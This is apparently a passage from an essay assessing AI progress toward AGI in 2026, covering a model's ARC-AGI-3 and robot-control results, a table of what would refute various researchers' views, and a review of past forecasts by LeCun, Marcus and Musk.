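Astra's abilities extend well beyond coloured grids to controlling robots, though it failed in most attempts. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that Astra, choosing a robot's movements one step at a time, succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on a set of tasks called RoboDojo. The best of 40 robot-control programs on the leaderboard managed 19.34%. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) calls Astra "a clear leap in embodied intelligence, but not its endpoint", and lists recovering from failure and transferring skills between tasks as remaining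 problems.

The known changes in memory management look like engineering, not a conceptual breakthrough, though OpenAI may have made other changes it hasn't described. Outsiders can't separate the causes without knowing what the company trained Astra on. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 therefore show that a trained network can learn unfamiliar games quickly, but not what made this possible.

ARC Prize's open competition may be a better test of new ideas, because entrants have to run their systems offline on one graphics chip within nine hours and so can't win through scale alone. ARC Prize scheduled the results for 4 December 2026.

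The foundation is also considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. It said before Astra that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote afterwards that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules, and its designers chose every goal. Working out a goal that someone else has set is a useful skill, but Darwin's work did not start from such a goal.

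### What would count against each view

In 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That is a clear standard, though it lets the goal move each time a model passes a test. Other people's views imply different tests:

| | What the view predicts | What would count against it | Has its holder said so? |
|---|---|---|---|
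| **Deutsch** | A theory of how minds create explanations will come before AGI | A scaled-up language model solves quantum gravity, and can say how and why it chose the problem | He agreed that this would be AGI. That it would refute his order of events is an inference |
| **Sutton** | Systems that learn from their own experience will overtake those that start from human text | Language models learn lastingly on the job and stay ahead of systems without human text | No, an inference |
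| **Marcus** | Networks need explicit symbols, and AGI won't arrive by 2029 | AI does three of his five listed tasks by 2029. For symbols, a network does them without symbolic tools | Yes for the tasks. The part about symbols is an inference |
| **Hassabis** | Even odds that one or two big ideas are missing, and AGI between 2031 and 2036 | No AGI by 2036. A bigger model of today's kind passing his Einstein test would suggest nothing was missing | The forecast and the test are his. What they would refute is an inference |
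| **Strong scaling** | Known methods will reach AGI with more computation, by about 2028 on Brockman's estimate | A hundredfold increase in computation leaves models unable to learn lastingly or choose good problems | Brockman gave the rough date. The rest is an inference |

Marcus set out his five tasks in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet. An AI would have to follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn any published proof into a form a computer can check. This year's Lean proofs bring AI much closer to the last task, but a list of successes doesn't show that it can convert any published proof. The robot results suggest that AI is still far from being able to do the cooking task.

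Hassabis's 50% forecast is the hardest to refute because it is compatible with either outcome. He would have to make many such predictions before anyone could tell whether he was good at forecasting.

Both sides can also explain away results that count against them. A defender of scaling can answer any failure by asking for more computation, so the row on strong scaling specifies a hundredfold increase to prevent this. A critic can answer any success by pointing to a new idea somewhere in the system, which an agreed test for what counts as a new idea would prevent.

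### Predictions that have come due

Some earlier claims are specific enough to check. Chollet was right that making language models bigger would not be enough for ARC-AGI-1. The ARC-AGI-3 paper reports that models that answer without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But the systems that succeeded were language models with more training and more time to reason, so people who expected language models to fail altogether were wrong.

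In January 2022, Yann LeCun made a bolder claim to the podcaster Lex Fridman: no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table moves the things on it. He was wrong about what text can teach, since chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun still has broader doubts about scaling language models, which is consistent because describing what happens to a cup is easier than picking one up.

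Two months later, Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. As a forecast that progress would stop, it failed badly. In 2024 he replied that the same basic problems remained, including made-up facts. He had a point, and still does, because Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test was 51%, according to TNW. But that was down from 92%, which suggests that progress on this problem has not stopped.

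On the other side, Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025, with chips and electricity as the main constraints. In January 2026, he said it might happen by the end of that year. Three months after his original date, the best model scored 0.50% on games that members of the public could finish.

A more modest extrapolation was more accurate. When Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a post on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, that extending the line on the chart would put scores near the maximum by the end of the year. He was half joking about people who extend lines on charts, but Astra scored near the maximum in September, if one counts its score with OpenAI's memory management.

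In March, ARC Prize said on its website that "scaling alone will not produce general intelligence", a forecast nobody can score yet. It had also expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games the AI could solve, but Astra needed about half as many as people per level, on average. ARC Prize reported this in the same post as the scores, and said its expectation now holds only for systems that search by brute force.
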